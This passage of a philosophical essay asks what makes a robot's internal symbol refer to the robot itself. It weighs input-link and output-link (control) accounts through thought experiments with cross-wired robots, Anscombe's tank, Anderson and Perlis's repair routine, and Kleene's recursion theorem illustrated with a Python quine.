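Sydney Shoemaker calls this *immunity to error through misidentification*. A judgement "I am F", made on certain grounds, is immune if the thinker can't know on those grounds that someone is F and be mistaken only in thinking that she is that person. Because immunity depends on the grounds, "My arm is bent" is immune when I feel the bend, but not when I see an arm in a mirror. An immune judgement can still be wrong in other ways. In an example of Perry's, someone who feels flushed may wrongly think she is blushing, but she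 can't be wrong about who feels flushed.

In a machine, immunity would depend on how the program produces an entry. Suppose A can find out in two ways that its arm is up. In the first, an overhead camera picks out a robot with a raised arm, and the program reads the number on its casing and writes "SELF has a raised arm" if it matches the number in A's memory. A smudged digit could make A mistake another robot for itself. In the second, the joint sensor writes directly under SELF. The sensor may stick or drift, but the program makes no comparison that could pick out the wrong robot.

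Anderson and Perlis accept that this immunity can fail, because crossed wires or brain damage could lead a system to attribute to itself a state that belongs to another. They borrow the case of a telepath who can't always tell whose mental states he is aware of, and who one day takes another person's sympathy for his own. So they make the guarantee conditional. If a system can identify itself and can attribute mental states to objects, and if the mechanism that attributes the states follows the labels on those objects, then the system won't mistake the bearer of a state when it attributes the state to itself. This comes close to saying that the labels will be right as long as nothing goes wrong with the labelling, but it does show where to look for faults, and Anderson and Perlis suggest using it to predict the deficits that people might have.

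### Crossed wires and a borrowed camera

Perry says "normally" because he can imagine exceptions. In one, a mad scientist sitting behind two people in a cinema connects the nerves from each one's stomach to the other's brain, so that the more one eats, the fuller the other feels. If the one with the empty stomach thinks "my stomach is full", she is wrong, but apparently only about whose stomach it is. Kapitan reports that O'Brien objects to perceptual accounts of "I" on the grounds that any bodily sense could in principle inform a person about someone else, so none is certain to be only about oneself.

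Suppose a technician does the same to robots A and B, connecting each robot's joint sensors to the other's controller. B's arm is up and A's is down, so A's memory now contains "SELF has a raised arm". As with the wrongly paired gauges, if the actual source fixed the referent, this entry would be a true statement about B.

Evans's view suggests that SELF may have lost its referent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he allows that "I" can fail to refer when its inputs come from different people, for example if a person's introspective information comes from one person and her bodily experience from another. It would seem to her that she was thinking about herself, but she would not be. A is in a similar position, since its oil gauge still reports on A while its joint sensors report on B. But swapping some cables doesn't seem enough to leave SELF without a referent. An engineer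 who says that A is wrong about its own arm seems to be right, and she couldn't be if SELF referred to nothing. Evans might reply that a few readings from the wrong system aren't enough to make reference fail, but then he would need to say how many are.

Perry's word "normally" gives a better answer, much as the appeal to function did for the gauges. In robots of this make, a joint sensor normally reports on the robot that receives its reading, so A's entry is about A and is false. But Perry defines the information as being about the person *who is in the state*. For robots, that phrase picks out A no matter where the cables run. We can then tell from the channels which of A's files is the self-notion, but the file is about A because it is in A.

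The origin rule can pick out the wrong object when an agent uses a borrowed camera. Suppose B carries the camera that feeds A, but A's software still uses the *R* and *t* for a camera on A's own mast. The object at the origin of A's perceptual space is now B. If oil leaks down B's side, A records the leak under SELF and drives to the repair bay, although nothing is wrong with A. "The object at the perceptual origin" is therefore one more description, which B satisfies here instead of A.

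With the right values of *R* and *t*, A could use B's camera as a remote eye and might even see itself from outside. But those values change whenever either robot moves, and A's joint sensors can't supply them. Anderson and Perlis imagine a rescue team whose robots all have direct access to one another's perceptions and beliefs. Each robot has to tag every perception and belief with the robot it came from. Otherwise JP-B4 might keep still because of a tiger near KQ-C5 and be hit by a train. They add that even if JP-B4 had richer information under "KQ-C5" than under its own token, "KQ-C5" would still not be JP-B4's symbol for itself. If they are right, neither the amount nor the directness of incoming information makes a symbol a robot's symbol for itself.

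Sight can similarly mislead people about their bodies. When experimenters touch a visible rubber arm and a person's own hidden arm at the same time, she may feel the touch in the rubber arm. Anderson and Perlis point out that she still feels it as a touch on *her* arm. She is wrong about where her arm is, but few people would conclude that when she says "I", she now refers to something partly made of rubber.

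### Anscombe's tank

In "The First Person" (1975), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined losing all sensory input. She would be floating in tepid water, unable to see or speak, with no feeling anywhere in her body, but she could still tell herself "I won't let this happen again". Anscombe used the case to argue that "I" does not refer to anything.

1. If "I" refers, its referent must be present to the thinker whenever she thinks "I", since she can't miss it or pick out the wrong thing.
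2. In the tank, her body is not present to her.
3. She can nevertheless think "I" there just as she did before.
4. So if "I" refers, it refers to something other than the human being in the tank, such as the immaterial thinking self that Descartes believed in.
5. But she would have no way of telling that the same self was present in each of her "I"-thoughts, or even that a single self was thinking them and not ten in unison.
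6. That makes the Cartesian self unacceptable as a referent, so "I" does not refer.

Anscombe's conclusion that "I" does not refer is hard to accept. If she thinks "I am in a tank", her thought is true exactly when she is in a tank, and the obvious explanation is that "I" stands for her. She accepted this rule about when such sentences are true, but denied that it makes "I" a referring expression.

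Evans rejected the first premise. A person can think "here" and mean the place she is in while perceiving nothing of it. She only needs to be disposed to let information about the place control her "here"-thoughts if it arrives, and to let those thoughts guide what she does there. Evans held that the same is true of "I". The thinker in the tank is still disposed to let bodily sensation control her "I"-thoughts when it returns.

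Kapitan reports that O'Brien doubts the comparison. People can go wrong with "here", for example by thinking they are under water when they are not, so a model based on "here" can't explain why they can't go wrong with "I". This is a stronger objection to Evans's explanation of immunity than to his reply to Anscombe, which requires only that a word can refer while the speaker is receiving no information from its referent.

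The reply has a different weakness when applied to robots. Suppose someone unplugs all of A's sensors but leaves the instructions that write incoming readings under SELF. A still has the disposition Evans describes, but it is a disposition to file whatever arrives at the connectors, and B's sensors would fit them as well as A's. While the connectors are empty, nothing in the disposition favours A over B. The claim that A's sensors are the ones that belong there relies on this being A's controller. The difficulty is less obvious in the human case because the thinker's nerves are numb but still in place.

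### Knowledge or reference

The input link seems to give an agent knowledge of itself without being enough to fix what its self-symbol refers to. If the symbol referred to whatever the information actually came from, then when A mistook information from B for information about itself, its belief would be true of B rather than a mistake about A. If the symbol refers to the normal or proper source of the information, something else must first pick out A, as the robot that is in the state or the robot whose connectors these are. Anderson and Perlis leave this question open. They assume for the sake of argument that "JP-B4" represents JP-B4, and ask how the right information gets filed under that symbol.

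The link may still be part of what makes a symbol a *self*-symbol. If A's own sensors could never report anything under a symbol, that symbol would be a poor candidate for A's "I". But sensor input may not be enough. Brinck and Gärdenfors (1999), in *Representation and Self-Awareness in Intentional Agents*, deny that perceptual content alone could make an agent aware of itself as placed in space and time. They hold that the content of such representations depends on the interaction between what the agent perceives and what it does.

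The case against the input link is weakest for a system that only keeps records, like the monitoring station with its temperature log. Suppose the log reads "SELF is at 31 degrees", but the station's cable has been connected to the neighbouring station's thermometer since installation. The log could be wrong about the station's own temperature, or it could be an accurate record of the neighbour's. The entry doesn't switch on a fan or set off an alarm, so the station runs the same way under either interpretation. Apart from the installer's intentions, the cable is as good a basis as anything for deciding which station the log is about.

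## Referring to the system one's actions control

The monitoring station's log would be easier to interpret if it had some effect. Suppose an engineer fits the station's casing with a fan that the program switches on whenever the log shows SELF above 30 degrees. The cable still runs to the neighbouring station's thermometer. On a day when only the neighbour overheats, the fan cools a station that is already cool. There is now a reason to call the entry false, because it triggered an action that would have been useful only if the station with the fan had been hot. The log here has an output link, since an entry containing the self-symbol controls what the station does.

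### Millikan's active self-thought

In *The Myth of the Essential Indexical*, a revision of her 1990 paper, Millikan (2021) argues that a self-symbol is special because of its connection to action. She agrees that the thoughts Perry called essential indexicals are essential, but denies that they are indexical.

To understand an indexical, one must already know which thing stands in the right relation to it. Millikan imagines an undated postcard from Barcelona on which Alvin writes "I am leaving for a few days in Rome". The reader knows that Alvin wrote the word "I" and that the card is in her hand, but she can't work out from these facts where Alvin is or how to reach him. So the relation that gives an indexical its referent may be useless for action. Conversely, someone about to lift a box has to take account of its weight relative to her own strength, but no indexical marks that relation.

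Millikan thinks that people act because of a mental term connected to their abilities. She writes her own as "@RM" and calls it her *active self-thought*. It stands for a person whose behaviour she knows how to bring about directly. She might also have a name or description for herself that isn't connected to her abilities in this way.

SELF stands for A in A's memory and for B in B's, so it might still look indexical. But A's program never has to check which robot its memory came from, as an engineer comparing the two robots' memories would. Millikan responds similarly to the suggestion that everyone thinks in one mental language with a single word for "I". She says that only someone reading other people's minds would have to check whose head the word was in. Ball, in *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts?*, also denies that indexical thoughts could explain Perry's cases, at least for minds that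 work by computation.

Millikan suspects that intentions usually don't represent the self. A honeybee's dance shows the direction of nectar relative to the hive and the sun, but no part of the dance can be varied to show the direction from somewhere else. Likewise, an intention doesn't need a name for the person who has it, because it guides only that person's actions. People say "and now to bed" without mentioning who is going. If Millikan is right, much of what an agent does involves no self-symbol, so there is no self-reference to explain in those cases.

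### The repair routine

Anderson and Perlis follow Millikan in explaining the leaking robot's behaviour by the connection between its symbols and its actions. Suppose JP-B4 has a rule that any robot leaking oil needs repair, and another that any robot needing repair and not yet at the shop should be the object of a routine called get_to_repair. The routine takes a robot's name and does three things:

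1. It finds the robot with that name.
2. It grabs that robot.
3. It tows that robot to the repair shop.

This works when KQ-C5 is leaking. But if JP-B4 acquires the belief leaking_oil(I), the rules pass "I" to the routine, which searches for a robot called I and finds none. JP-B4 reports that it is "unable to find I" and keeps leaking. So having a symbol spelled "I" isn't enough to produce the right action.

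Anderson and Perlis then change the routine to check the name first. If the name is "JP-B4", the robot drives to the shop. Otherwise it finds, grabs and tows as before. Now leaking_oil(JP-B4) has the right effect, but leaking_oil(I) still starts the fruitless search. They also give the robot a language module that follows the English rules for "I". When JP-B4 reports the belief leaking_oil(JP-B4), it says "I am leaking oil", and when another robot says "I am tired", JP-B4 records that the speaker is tired. JP-B4 therefore uses the English pronoun correctly, but the symbol that gets it to the shop is "JP-B4". The engineers could have used "I" inside the program instead if they had written the special case for "I".

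From this example Anderson and Perlis draw a definition. The token "JP-B4" is a self-representation for JP-B4 just in case

1. JP-B4 represents with the token,
2. the token represents JP-B4, and
3. any action that JP-B4 takes under a description with this token as its direct object is in fact directed at JP-B4.

In the supermarket, "the only bearded philosopher in the market" meets the first two conditions for Perry but fails the third, because an intention to stop that philosopher would not make Perry stop his cart. Anderson and Perlis also report that some patients with brain damage, when told to put cream on their faces, put it on their reflections in the mirror. (They learned of this through personal communication with a rehabilitation centre, not from a published study.)

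The third condition is strict because it covers *any* such action. A special case in get_to_repair does not help with washing or recharging. If the washing routine only finds and grabs its target, a dirty JP-B4 will go looking for a robot called JP-B4, and the token will fail the condition even though it works for repairs. A more reasonable condition would require success across most of the actions for which the robot uses the token.

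The definition doesn't explain reference, because its second condition takes reference for granted. The third condition also mentions JP-B4 when it states what the action must affect, so it can test a token only after something else has settled which robot is in question. But Anderson and Perlis also claim that what a token represents depends partly on how it guides action. Testing this claim requires an account of control that doesn't name the robot in advance.

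### O'Brien on agent's awareness

JP-B4 can drive to the shop without any awareness of doing so. In *Self-Knowing Agents*, O'Brien argues that awareness of one's own actions explains how people refer to themselves self-consciously. Kapitan sets out three conditions in her account. A person who refers to herself in the first person

- uses "I" as governed by the producer rule,
- can know, when she uses it, that she is referring to herself, and
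- has *agent's awareness* of her own thinking and speaking, which doesn't depend on a prior ability to use "I".

The first and third conditions are meant to explain the second. A speaker is aware of producing the word, so she can tell from the rule that the word refers to her. According to the review of *Self-Knowing Agents* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, O'Brien also claims that agent's awareness grounds first-person reference.

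According to Butterfill (2009), in *Review of Self-Knowing Agents by Lucy O'Brien*, an agent has agent's awareness by virtue of controlling an action, and control involves evaluating possibilities. This awareness is not a kind of perception. In O'Brien's example, someone believes that P, that P implies Q, and that Q is false. After considering what to think, she gives up the last belief and accepts Q. O'Brien holds that this person can do all this without attributing any belief to herself. But because the change came from her own assessment, she is entitled to regard it as something she did.

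This would give Lewis's two gods a way to find out who they are. A god with agent's awareness of throwing down manna would know that he himself was throwing it, and he would know from his knowledge of the world which god throws manna. The gods can therefore remain ignorant of who they are only if they lack this awareness.

Kapitan objects that O'Brien's explanation of agent's awareness may already assume first-person thought. When he deliberates about getting to his office, he considers whether *he himself* is to go by bicycle or by car. He already thinks of these as possibilities for himself, so they can't explain how he comes to think of an action as his own. One reply, suggested by Millikan's view of intentions, is that Kapitan could weigh "go by bicycle" against "go by car" without representing who would go, since his decision can move only him. Simple planning programs do something similar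 when they score "turn left" and "stop" without a variable for the robot that would act, although O'Brien may want more than this from rational assessment.

Kapitan's other objection is that some first-person thoughts aren't actions. "I feel warm" may simply occur to someone, and a person convulsed with anger may have first-person thoughts she can't control. O'Brien suggests that a person has control even over her passive thoughts, but Kapitan doubts this. The angry person's "I" refers to her whether or not she controls the thought. This suggests that agent's awareness explains how people often *know* whom they are referring to, rather than what makes every "I" refer.

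### Defining control

A better starting point for machines is a definition of control that doesn't require awareness or deliberation. Let *U* be a command from a controller and *X* some feature of the world, such as the speed of a wheel. The command controls *X* if setting the command differently would change *X*. More exactly, *U* controls *X* if there are two settings, *u* and *u*′, such that

*X*(do *U* = *u*) ≠ *X*(do *U* = *u*′),

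with the background conditions the same on both sides. Here "do" means that someone sets the command from outside rather than waiting for the controller to issue it. If the outcome involves chance, the comparison is between the probabilities of the different values of *X*.

Setting a command is different from watching what happens when the controller issues it. Suppose A and B follow the same timetable, so that B moves forward whenever A's controller issues "forward". The correlation is perfect. But if a technician sets A's command to "stop", A stops and B keeps going. A's command therefore controls A's wheels and not B's. (A robot can try something similar by varying its own commands and comparing its *efference copies*, or internal copies of those commands, with what its sensors report.)

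On a simple output account, SELF refers to whatever is controlled by the commands issued from states containing SELF. This gives the right referents for A and B. It also handles misfiled descriptions and wrongly paired gauges, because they change what A's program stores under SELF but not which wheels A's commands turn.

### Brooms, doors and subordinates

The simple account covers too much. A's commands control a broom when A picks it up, and the cold-store door when A opens it by radio signal. Similarly, if a foreman decides to have the van brought round, an obedient driver fetches it, and the driver would have stayed where he was if the foreman had decided otherwise. But nobody supposes that the foreman's "I" refers partly to the driver.

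Millikan's word "directly" suggests counting only the things a command controls without intermediaries. But A's commands reach even its wheels through a motor driver and a gearbox, and the door might have a simpler mechanism. Another proposal excludes anything with its own controller. This removes the human driver, who can refuse, but leaves the broom and the door. It might also exclude A's emergency brake if the brake has a separate controller.

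Perhaps the range of commands matters more. Most commands issued from states containing SELF affect A's wheels, while only a few affect the door. This criterion would usually exclude a borrowed broom but might include one bolted permanently to a sweeping robot, which seems reasonable. It doesn't give a sharp boundary, though, and a foreman who spends all day directing one driver might control more of the driver's movements than of his own.

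Control also leaves out parts of the robot that SELF should include. No command changes A's serial plate or the thickness of its casing. If SELF referred only to what A's commands control, it might stand for the wheels, the arm and the door but not the oil tank, and then "SELF is leaking oil" would be hard to interpret. One can say instead that SELF refers to the whole robot that the controlled parts belong to. But then something other than control, such as how the designers put the robot together, would have to exclude the broom and the door.

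### Paralysis

The simple output account also covers too little. Someone who wakes from an operation completely paralysed may think "I can't move", and her thought is true and about her. But different motor commands would have no effect outside her nervous system, so the account implies that "I" refers to nothing, or to only part of her nervous system.

O'Brien can reply that the woman still controls her thinking, as Kapitan's anaesthetised amnesiac does. But this reply helps less in the case of a robot. Suppose A's motors seize and a diagnostic routine automatically writes "SELF cannot move". A hasn't assessed any possibilities, and no action results from the entry, yet the entry seems to be true of A.

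Paralysis causes a different problem for Anderson and Perlis's third condition. If JP-B4's motors seize and it takes no actions, then trivially every action it takes on "JP-B4" is directed at JP-B4, and so is every action it takes on "the robot at bay 4". If JP-B4 is in that bay, this description also meets all three conditions, so it counts as a self-representation until someone repairs the motors.

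The obvious correction is to ask which system the actions *would* affect if JP-B4 could move. The answer depends on whether a technician frees JP-B4's own wheels or connects its controller to the wheels of KQ-C5. Only freeing its own wheels seems to restore JP-B4, but that is because the controller already belongs to JP-B4. Evans's reply to Anscombe had the same difficulty with A's empty connectors.

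### A self-symbol that may refer to nothing

Ismael and Pollock, in *So You Think You Exist?*, ask why anyone designing an agent would give it a self-symbol. A program that chooses chess moves by reasoning needs to distinguish the present position from possible future ones, but it doesn't need a symbol for itself, and neither does an agent that only observes the world. An agent needs one when it has goals about itself, learns what it can do and remembers what it did before.

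An agent in a predictable environment might be able to refer to itself by a description. If "the first type 17 robot constructed" were guaranteed to fit the agent, its designers could write its goals in terms of that description and connect its perceptual reports to it. But if the agent found out that nothing fitted the description, it would have to give up all the knowledge of its surroundings that it had acquired by locating things relative to that robot. Ismael and Pollock conclude that a flexible reasoning agent needs a *non-descriptive* self-designator, a symbol whose referent isn't fixed by anything the agent believes about itself.

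From this they develop an argument for *nolipsism*, the view that there are no selves for such symbols to stand for.

1. If the symbol has a referent, something about its role in the agent's reasoning, together with how the agent's body is situated in the world, must determine it.
2. The reasoning works as long as the program handles the symbol in the right way, whether or not the symbol refers to anything.
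3. The agent's beliefs about itself can conflict with every physical candidate for the referent.
4. A non-physical self would explain nothing about how the agent works.
5. So there is no reason to think that the symbol refers to anything.

For the third step, Ismael and Pollock imagine an agent whose eyes are on long stalks, so it takes itself to be three feet in front of its head, where there may be no physical object. They also imagine ceiling-mounted electronics that control robot hands on carts around the room. Workers replace the hands every night, but the agent remembers pursuing its plans over several days. If it persists through those replacements, it can't be the set of hands.

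Ismael and Pollock don't endorse nolipsism. They think it would be irrational for a person to conclude "I do not exist", because the ways of reasoning she can't give up commit her to existing. They end by saying that they don't know what to conclude.

The third step seems the weakest. It relies on the agent's beliefs about where and what it is, although Ismael and Pollock have just argued that the symbol is non-descriptive. An agent with eyes on stalks could be wrong about where it is. Ismael and Pollock answer that giving up its belief about where it is would undermine everything it knows by sight. But they also say that vision could in principle locate objects relative to "here" without locating them relative to "me". An agent with such vision could keep its belief that an apple is in front of *here* and give up the belief that it is there itself.

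Their comparison with a satellite-navigation display is harder to answer. The pointer might represent the device, the device's location or the pointer itself, and the display works equally well under any of these interpretations. Similarly, A's behaviour may not settle whether SELF stands for the robot or only for its controller. But this uncertainty doesn't mean SELF has no referent in any useful sense. The robot and its controller are both at bay 4 and B is at bay 9, so "SELF is at bay 4" is true whether SELF stands for the robot or the controller.

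### Role or reference

Ismael and Pollock are right that A's program can manipulate SELF without checking whether it refers. But the program's handling of SELF doesn't fully explain why A's actions succeed. Suppose a technician swaps the motor cables of A and B. A's own gauge correctly detects a leak, and A's program stores "SELF is leaking oil" and issues the usual command. B then drives to the repair bay, while A stays where it is, still leaking. A's program has used SELF as it did before, so the cause of the failure must lie outside the program.

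*Putting I-Thoughts to Work*, a paper forthcoming in The Journal of Philosophy, uses a similar point about success to object to Millikan. The objection starts from the principle that a representation's relation to what it represents explains why it succeeds at its job. For example, someone looking for a restaurant in New York will do better with a map of New York than with a map of Paris, even if she reads both equally well.

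The paper's main example is a pupil named Santiago, who hears an angry teacher shout "Please, leave the room!" If his self-symbol were an ordinary name, the rule that "Santiago" stands for Santiago would not explain why he leaves, because he could think about Santiago without knowing that he is Santiago. Millikan can add that Santiago's self-symbol is directly connected to his abilities. According to the paper, this makes the connection with action too tight, since he might think "he is talking to me" and defiantly stay. The paper's preferred explanation is a *reflexive rule*, a counterpart of the producer rule for thoughts, by which a token of "I" stands for the person thinking it.

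The objection about defiance isn't very strong, because Millikan needs only a connection between the symbol and Santiago's abilities, and Santiago is also able to stay in his seat. But the reflexive rule has an advantage in the warehouse, since it covers both robots, whereas treating SELF as a name requires a separate rule for each.

The swapped motor cables also show why control and reference can differ. On the simple output account, A's SELF now stands for B, so "SELF is leaking oil" is false. An engineer would more naturally say that A correctly detected its own leak and moved the wrong robot. Choosing the referent by the role of the symbol's user seemed best when the gauges were wrongly paired, but here it also wrongly selects B, because the trip would have been worthwhile only if B had been leaking. SELF seems to refer to A in both cases, with the mistake in A's entry when the gauges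 are swapped and in the movement that follows when the motor cables are swapped.

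## Whether the causal account is circular

Swapped motor cables make the simple output account pick the wrong robot. A more basic objection is that nobody can apply the account without first settling what it is meant to explain. The objection is easiest to see when a person applies the account to herself:

1. "I" refers to the system that my actions control.
2. To find that system, I have to pick out my actions from everything else that happens.
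3. To pick them out as mine, I must already be able to refer to myself.
4. So the account works only for someone whose "I" already refers.

The same argument applies to the input link, with "my sensors" in place of "my actions". Defining my actions as the ones my will produces doesn't help because, as Ismael (2014) points out in *On Being Someone*, one can then ask what makes an act of will mine.

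Kapitan quotes O'Brien's version of the worry, which is that a speaker's knowledge that she is referring to herself already seems to involve a first-person thought. Kapitan doubts that the agent's awareness that O'Brien appeals to can supply this knowledge without such a thought. The knowledge has to represent the speaker in some way. If it represents her as "I", the account is circular. Otherwise, O'Brien needs to say how it represents her.

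### Shoemaker's regress

Sydney Shoemaker gave the third premise its best-known support in a 1968 paper, *Self-Reference and Self-Awareness*. Suppose a person could know things about herself only by identifying some object as herself. To conclude "I am *a*" about an object *a* that she perceives, she must know that *a* has some property G and that she alone has G. But knowing that she alone has G is already knowledge about herself. If she got it by identifying herself with some object *b*, she must have relied on another property, H, and on knowing that she alone has H. This regress continues forever unless at some point she knows something about herself without identifying an object as herself.

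Introspection doesn't stop the regress. The only self a person's introspection could show her is her own, but Shoemaker argues that she could use this fact to recognise herself only if she already knew that she was the one introspecting (discussed in Zahavi 2007, *The Heidelberg School and the Limits of Reflection*).

Anderson and Perlis's regress about the leaking robot has the same form. Both versions show that some self-knowledge doesn't rest on identification, but neither proves that self-knowledge begins with a special inner acquaintance. According to *Self-Identification and Self-Reference*, Shoemaker thinks that referring to oneself depends on judgements immune to misidentification, such as "I feel pain".

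This supports the circularity objection but also weakens it. The second premise presupposes that I find my actions by sorting them from other people's. If I know about my actions in the way I know about my pains, I don't have to sort them.

Kapitan prefers to keep identification. In his view, a person applies the concept "I" to a self-aware experiencer at the point of origin of a perspective. But the two gods each have a perspective, and each has to pick out his own. Kapitan can answer that a thinker is immediately aware of the contents of only one perspective. In that case, a fact about the thinker's situation, not a further judgement, makes that perspective the right one.

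### Henrich and the reflection theory

Dieter Henrich found a related circle in theories of self-consciousness, and he credited the discovery to the philosopher J. G. Fichte. Henrich and the philosophers he influenced, known as the Heidelberg School, criticized the *reflection theory*, which holds that a mind becomes aware of itself by directing one mental state at another. Zahavi makes the same criticism of recent *higher-order* theories, such as David Rosenthal's and Peter Carruthers's, which hold that a mental state is conscious when its owner is suitably aware of being in it.

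Let P be a pain and Q a further state about P. The theory has to explain how P comes to seem *mine*. For that, Q must be about P and also present P as belonging to the same subject as Q, which requires the subject to be acquainted with itself already. If that acquaintance comes from another reflection, the same question arises about that reflection, which leads to a regress. If Q involves self-awareness from the start, the theory has assumed what it set out to explain. On the Heidelberg reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* (2017) summarises, Fichte concluded that people must have an immediate acquaintance with themselves that comes before any reflection.

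The causal account concerns reference, and warehouse robots may have no conscious states. Anderson and Perlis say that their puzzle doesn't depend on consciousness. But one step of Henrich's argument still applies. Suppose a monitoring routine in A's controller reads temperatures from a network and stores "arm 3 is hot". Arm 3 is A's arm, but that fact alone doesn't lead A to rest it. An engineer can fix the fault by having the routine store the reading under SELF. The Heidelberg School would say that A still lacks any awareness of the arm as its own, and nothing in the causal account answers that objection.

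### Bermúdez's paradox

In a 1998 book, Bermúdez located the circle between thought and language. *The Paradox of Self-Consciousness*, a review of the book under its own title, reduces the paradox to a conflict between two claims:

- We must explain a person's capacity to use "I" by her capacity to think first-person thoughts.
- We can explain the capacity for a kind of thought only by explaining the capacity to express it in language. Bermúdez calls this the *Thought-Language Principle*.

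Together these explain each capacity in terms of the other. Another review, Metapsychology's *The Paradox of Self Consciousness*, notes that Bermúdez finds two circles here, one in the explanation and one in the capacities themselves. If a child needed first-person thoughts before she could master "I", and needed to master "I" before she could have first-person thoughts, she could never acquire either. Bermúdez's *Acquisition Constraint* requires that people be able to acquire any such capacity in the normal course of development, so it rules out any theory with this result.

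Bermúdez responds to the paradox by rejecting the Thought-Language Principle. He argues that a creature can have first-person thoughts with *nonconceptual* content without possessing the concepts needed to describe that content. *Nonconceptual Self-Consciousness?* suggests treating nonconceptual content in general as a kind of know-how, which would tie it to what a creature can do. Garrett, in *Bermúdez on self-consciousness*, denies that there was a paradox to solve. He thinks it arises only for an implausible "deflationary theory" of self-consciousness, although he does see a puzzle about how self-consciousness is connected with "I"-thoughts.

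The Thought-Language Principle has little appeal for a robot, since JP-B4 gets itself repaired with a token that isn't the English "I". Anderson and Perlis argue that nonconceptual content wouldn't solve their problem either, which seems right. They want to know what makes *any* representation a representation of oneself, and calling the content nonconceptual doesn't explain what makes it first-personal.

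### A relation that only has to hold

The simplest reply to the circularity objection is that A never has to apply the causal account. A footprint in the snow is the print of whoever made it, whether or not anyone finds out who that was. Similarly, the account describes what makes SELF stand for A, and A need not know any of it. A theorist can state the account without using "my":

For any system *x* and any self-symbol *t* in its memory, *t* refers to *x* if *x* stands in relation C to *t*.

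Here C might be the relation that a robot bears to *t* when states containing *t* control the robot's wheels. An engineer could use this rule to work out what SELF stands for in each robot without thinking about herself. The second premise of the objection is then false, because it rests on a confusion between having a referent and looking for one.

Kapitan's criticism of O'Brien on the producer rule supports this reply. He argues that the rule helps a *hearer* work out whom a speaker means by "I", but that the speaker doesn't use it to arrive at her own first-person thoughts. When Mach realised that he was the shabby pedagogue, he did not first find an "I" in his mind and then ask who had produced it. This counts against O'Brien, who requires the thinker to have mastered the rule, but not against an account that only requires the thinker to conform to a rule.

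Some people with schizophrenia report that other people's thoughts are entering their minds. If such a thought is really the patient's own, she is denying a relation that holds, and her denial is false because "mine" stands for her. If "mine" covered only what she recognises as hers, it would be hard to say what she was wrong about. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one could take these patients at their word, and accept that a thought can occur within a person's mind without being hers.)

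The reply leaves self-consciousness unexplained. Anscombe imagined a society in which each person has a different letter on the chest, and everyone has the same letter on the inside of the wrist. People use the chest letters to report what others do and the wrist letter to report what they do themselves. The rule is that the wrist letter refers to whoever uses it, but Anscombe thought that these people might still lack self-consciousness, because each might be reporting on herself just as she would on anyone else. One could change the rule so that each person uses the letter to refer to *she herself*, but "she herself" makes sense only to someone who already understands "I". The causal theorist can avoid this circle by keeping the original rule, but then she needs something besides reference to explain what Anscombe's people lack. The input and output links are the natural candidates, but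 Henrich's followers would not accept them as enough.

### Putting the relation into a description

*Causal descriptivism* is the view that an expression refers through a description that mentions the causal relation. For a name, the description might be "the person at the start of the chain through which I got the name 'Gödel'". For SELF, it might be "the robot that these commands control". That description would usually pick out the same robot as a purely causal account, so causal descriptivism may look like a harmless rewording of that account.

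If the agent has to represent the causal relation, it must also represent the commands at one end of it, and something must fix what "these commands" stands for in A's memory. If it means "my commands", the account is circular again. If it abbreviates another description, such as "the commands in buffer 7", it doesn't single out A's commands, because B also has a buffer 7. In A's program, "buffer 7" does refer to A's own buffer, because A's processor looks it up in A's memory. But then a relation that A doesn't represent is fixing the reference, and it could have fixed the referent of SELF without the description.

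O'Brien makes a similar objection to Christopher Peacocke's proposal that "I" means "the thinker of these thoughts". As Kapitan reports it, either "these thoughts" amounts to "my thoughts", or the thinker has no guarantee that the person the description picks out is herself. P. F. Strawson and Evans argued that a person can refer to her own experiences only if she can already refer to herself. If they were right, pointing inward at a thought or a command would not avoid the circularity either.

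A descriptivist could follow Lewis and treat ascribing a property to oneself as basic. But then the account of the description depends on self-ascription, so the descriptivist can't use the description to explain self-ascription.

It is also doubtful that people need any such description. Howell (2006) writes in *Self Knowledge and Self Reference* that descriptive knowledge seems neither necessary nor sufficient for basic "I"-thoughts. For example, a child can think "I'm hungry" without knowing what controls what.

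### Commands on a private line

A second reply appeals to the wiring. Suppose both robots receive their wheel commands over one radio channel, and each set of wheels has an address. A's controller has to send "17: forward" to move A's wheels. If it sends "18: forward", B moves instead, so the controller needs the right address for its own wheels. Now suppose that a cable runs from A's controller only to A's wheels. The controller can then send just "forward", with no address to get wrong. Fixed sensors did the same for information in Anderson and Perlis's robot, where readings about the robot needed no sorting.

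Philosophers say that "It is raining" has an *unarticulated constituent*, because it concerns a place that no word in the sentence stands for. "Forward" concerns A in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one way an agent could get from a state that merely concerns it to one that contains a symbol for it. The account relies on *self-tracking* sources, which are ways of learning that can inform a person only about herself. If people can remember only their own experiences from the inside, someone who remembers being cold can think "I was cold" without checking who it was. A's program could likewise log "SELF moved forward" whenever "forward" goes down the cable.

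This explains why A can act without identifying itself, which answers the third premise for actions of this kind. But the log is reliable only as long as nobody moves the cable, so real wiring doesn't meet the condition that a self-tracking source *can only* be about its owner. And although the wiring shows when it is safe to write SELF, nobody can call the entry right or wrong until SELF has a referent.

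A private line doesn't seem necessary either. With the radio channel, A works well if an installer stored the number 17 in its memory. In that case the installer did the identifying, but SELF in A's memory seems just as much a symbol for A.

### A program that obtains its own text

A third reply comes from the theory of computation. Stephen Kleene's *recursion theorem* of 1938 shows that a program can obtain its own text without looking for it. Give every program a number, and let φ_*e* be the function that program *e* computes. For every computable function *t* of two arguments, there is a program *e* such that, for every input *y*,

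φ_*e*(*y*) = *t*(*e*, *y*).

A programmer can therefore write *t* as if its first argument were the finished program's own text, and the theorem guarantees that such a program exists.

Let fix(*x*, *w*) be the number of the program obtained by fixing the first input of program *x* at *w*.

1. The function *g*(*x*, *y*) = *t*(fix(*x*, *x*), *y*) is computable, so some program *p* computes it.
2. Let *e* = fix(*p*, *p*), which is the program *p* with its own number as its first input.
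3. Then φ_*e*(*y*) = φ_*p*(*p*, *y*) = *t*(fix(*p*, *p*), *y*) = *t*(*e*, *y*).

A *quine*, named after the philosopher W. V. Quine, is a program that prints its own text. This one is in the language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template. The second line prints the template, replacing `%r` with a quoted copy of the template and `%%` with `%`. The output is the same two lines. The program never opens its own file or compares itself with other programs to identify itself.

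So a system can have a complete and correct description of its own program without having had an earlier description, which the regress seemed to rule out. But the description is of a *program*, and A and B each run a separate *instance*, or running process, of the same program. If both run the quine, they print identical text. As with the shared map, the program can tell the robots apart only if it has an input that differs between them.

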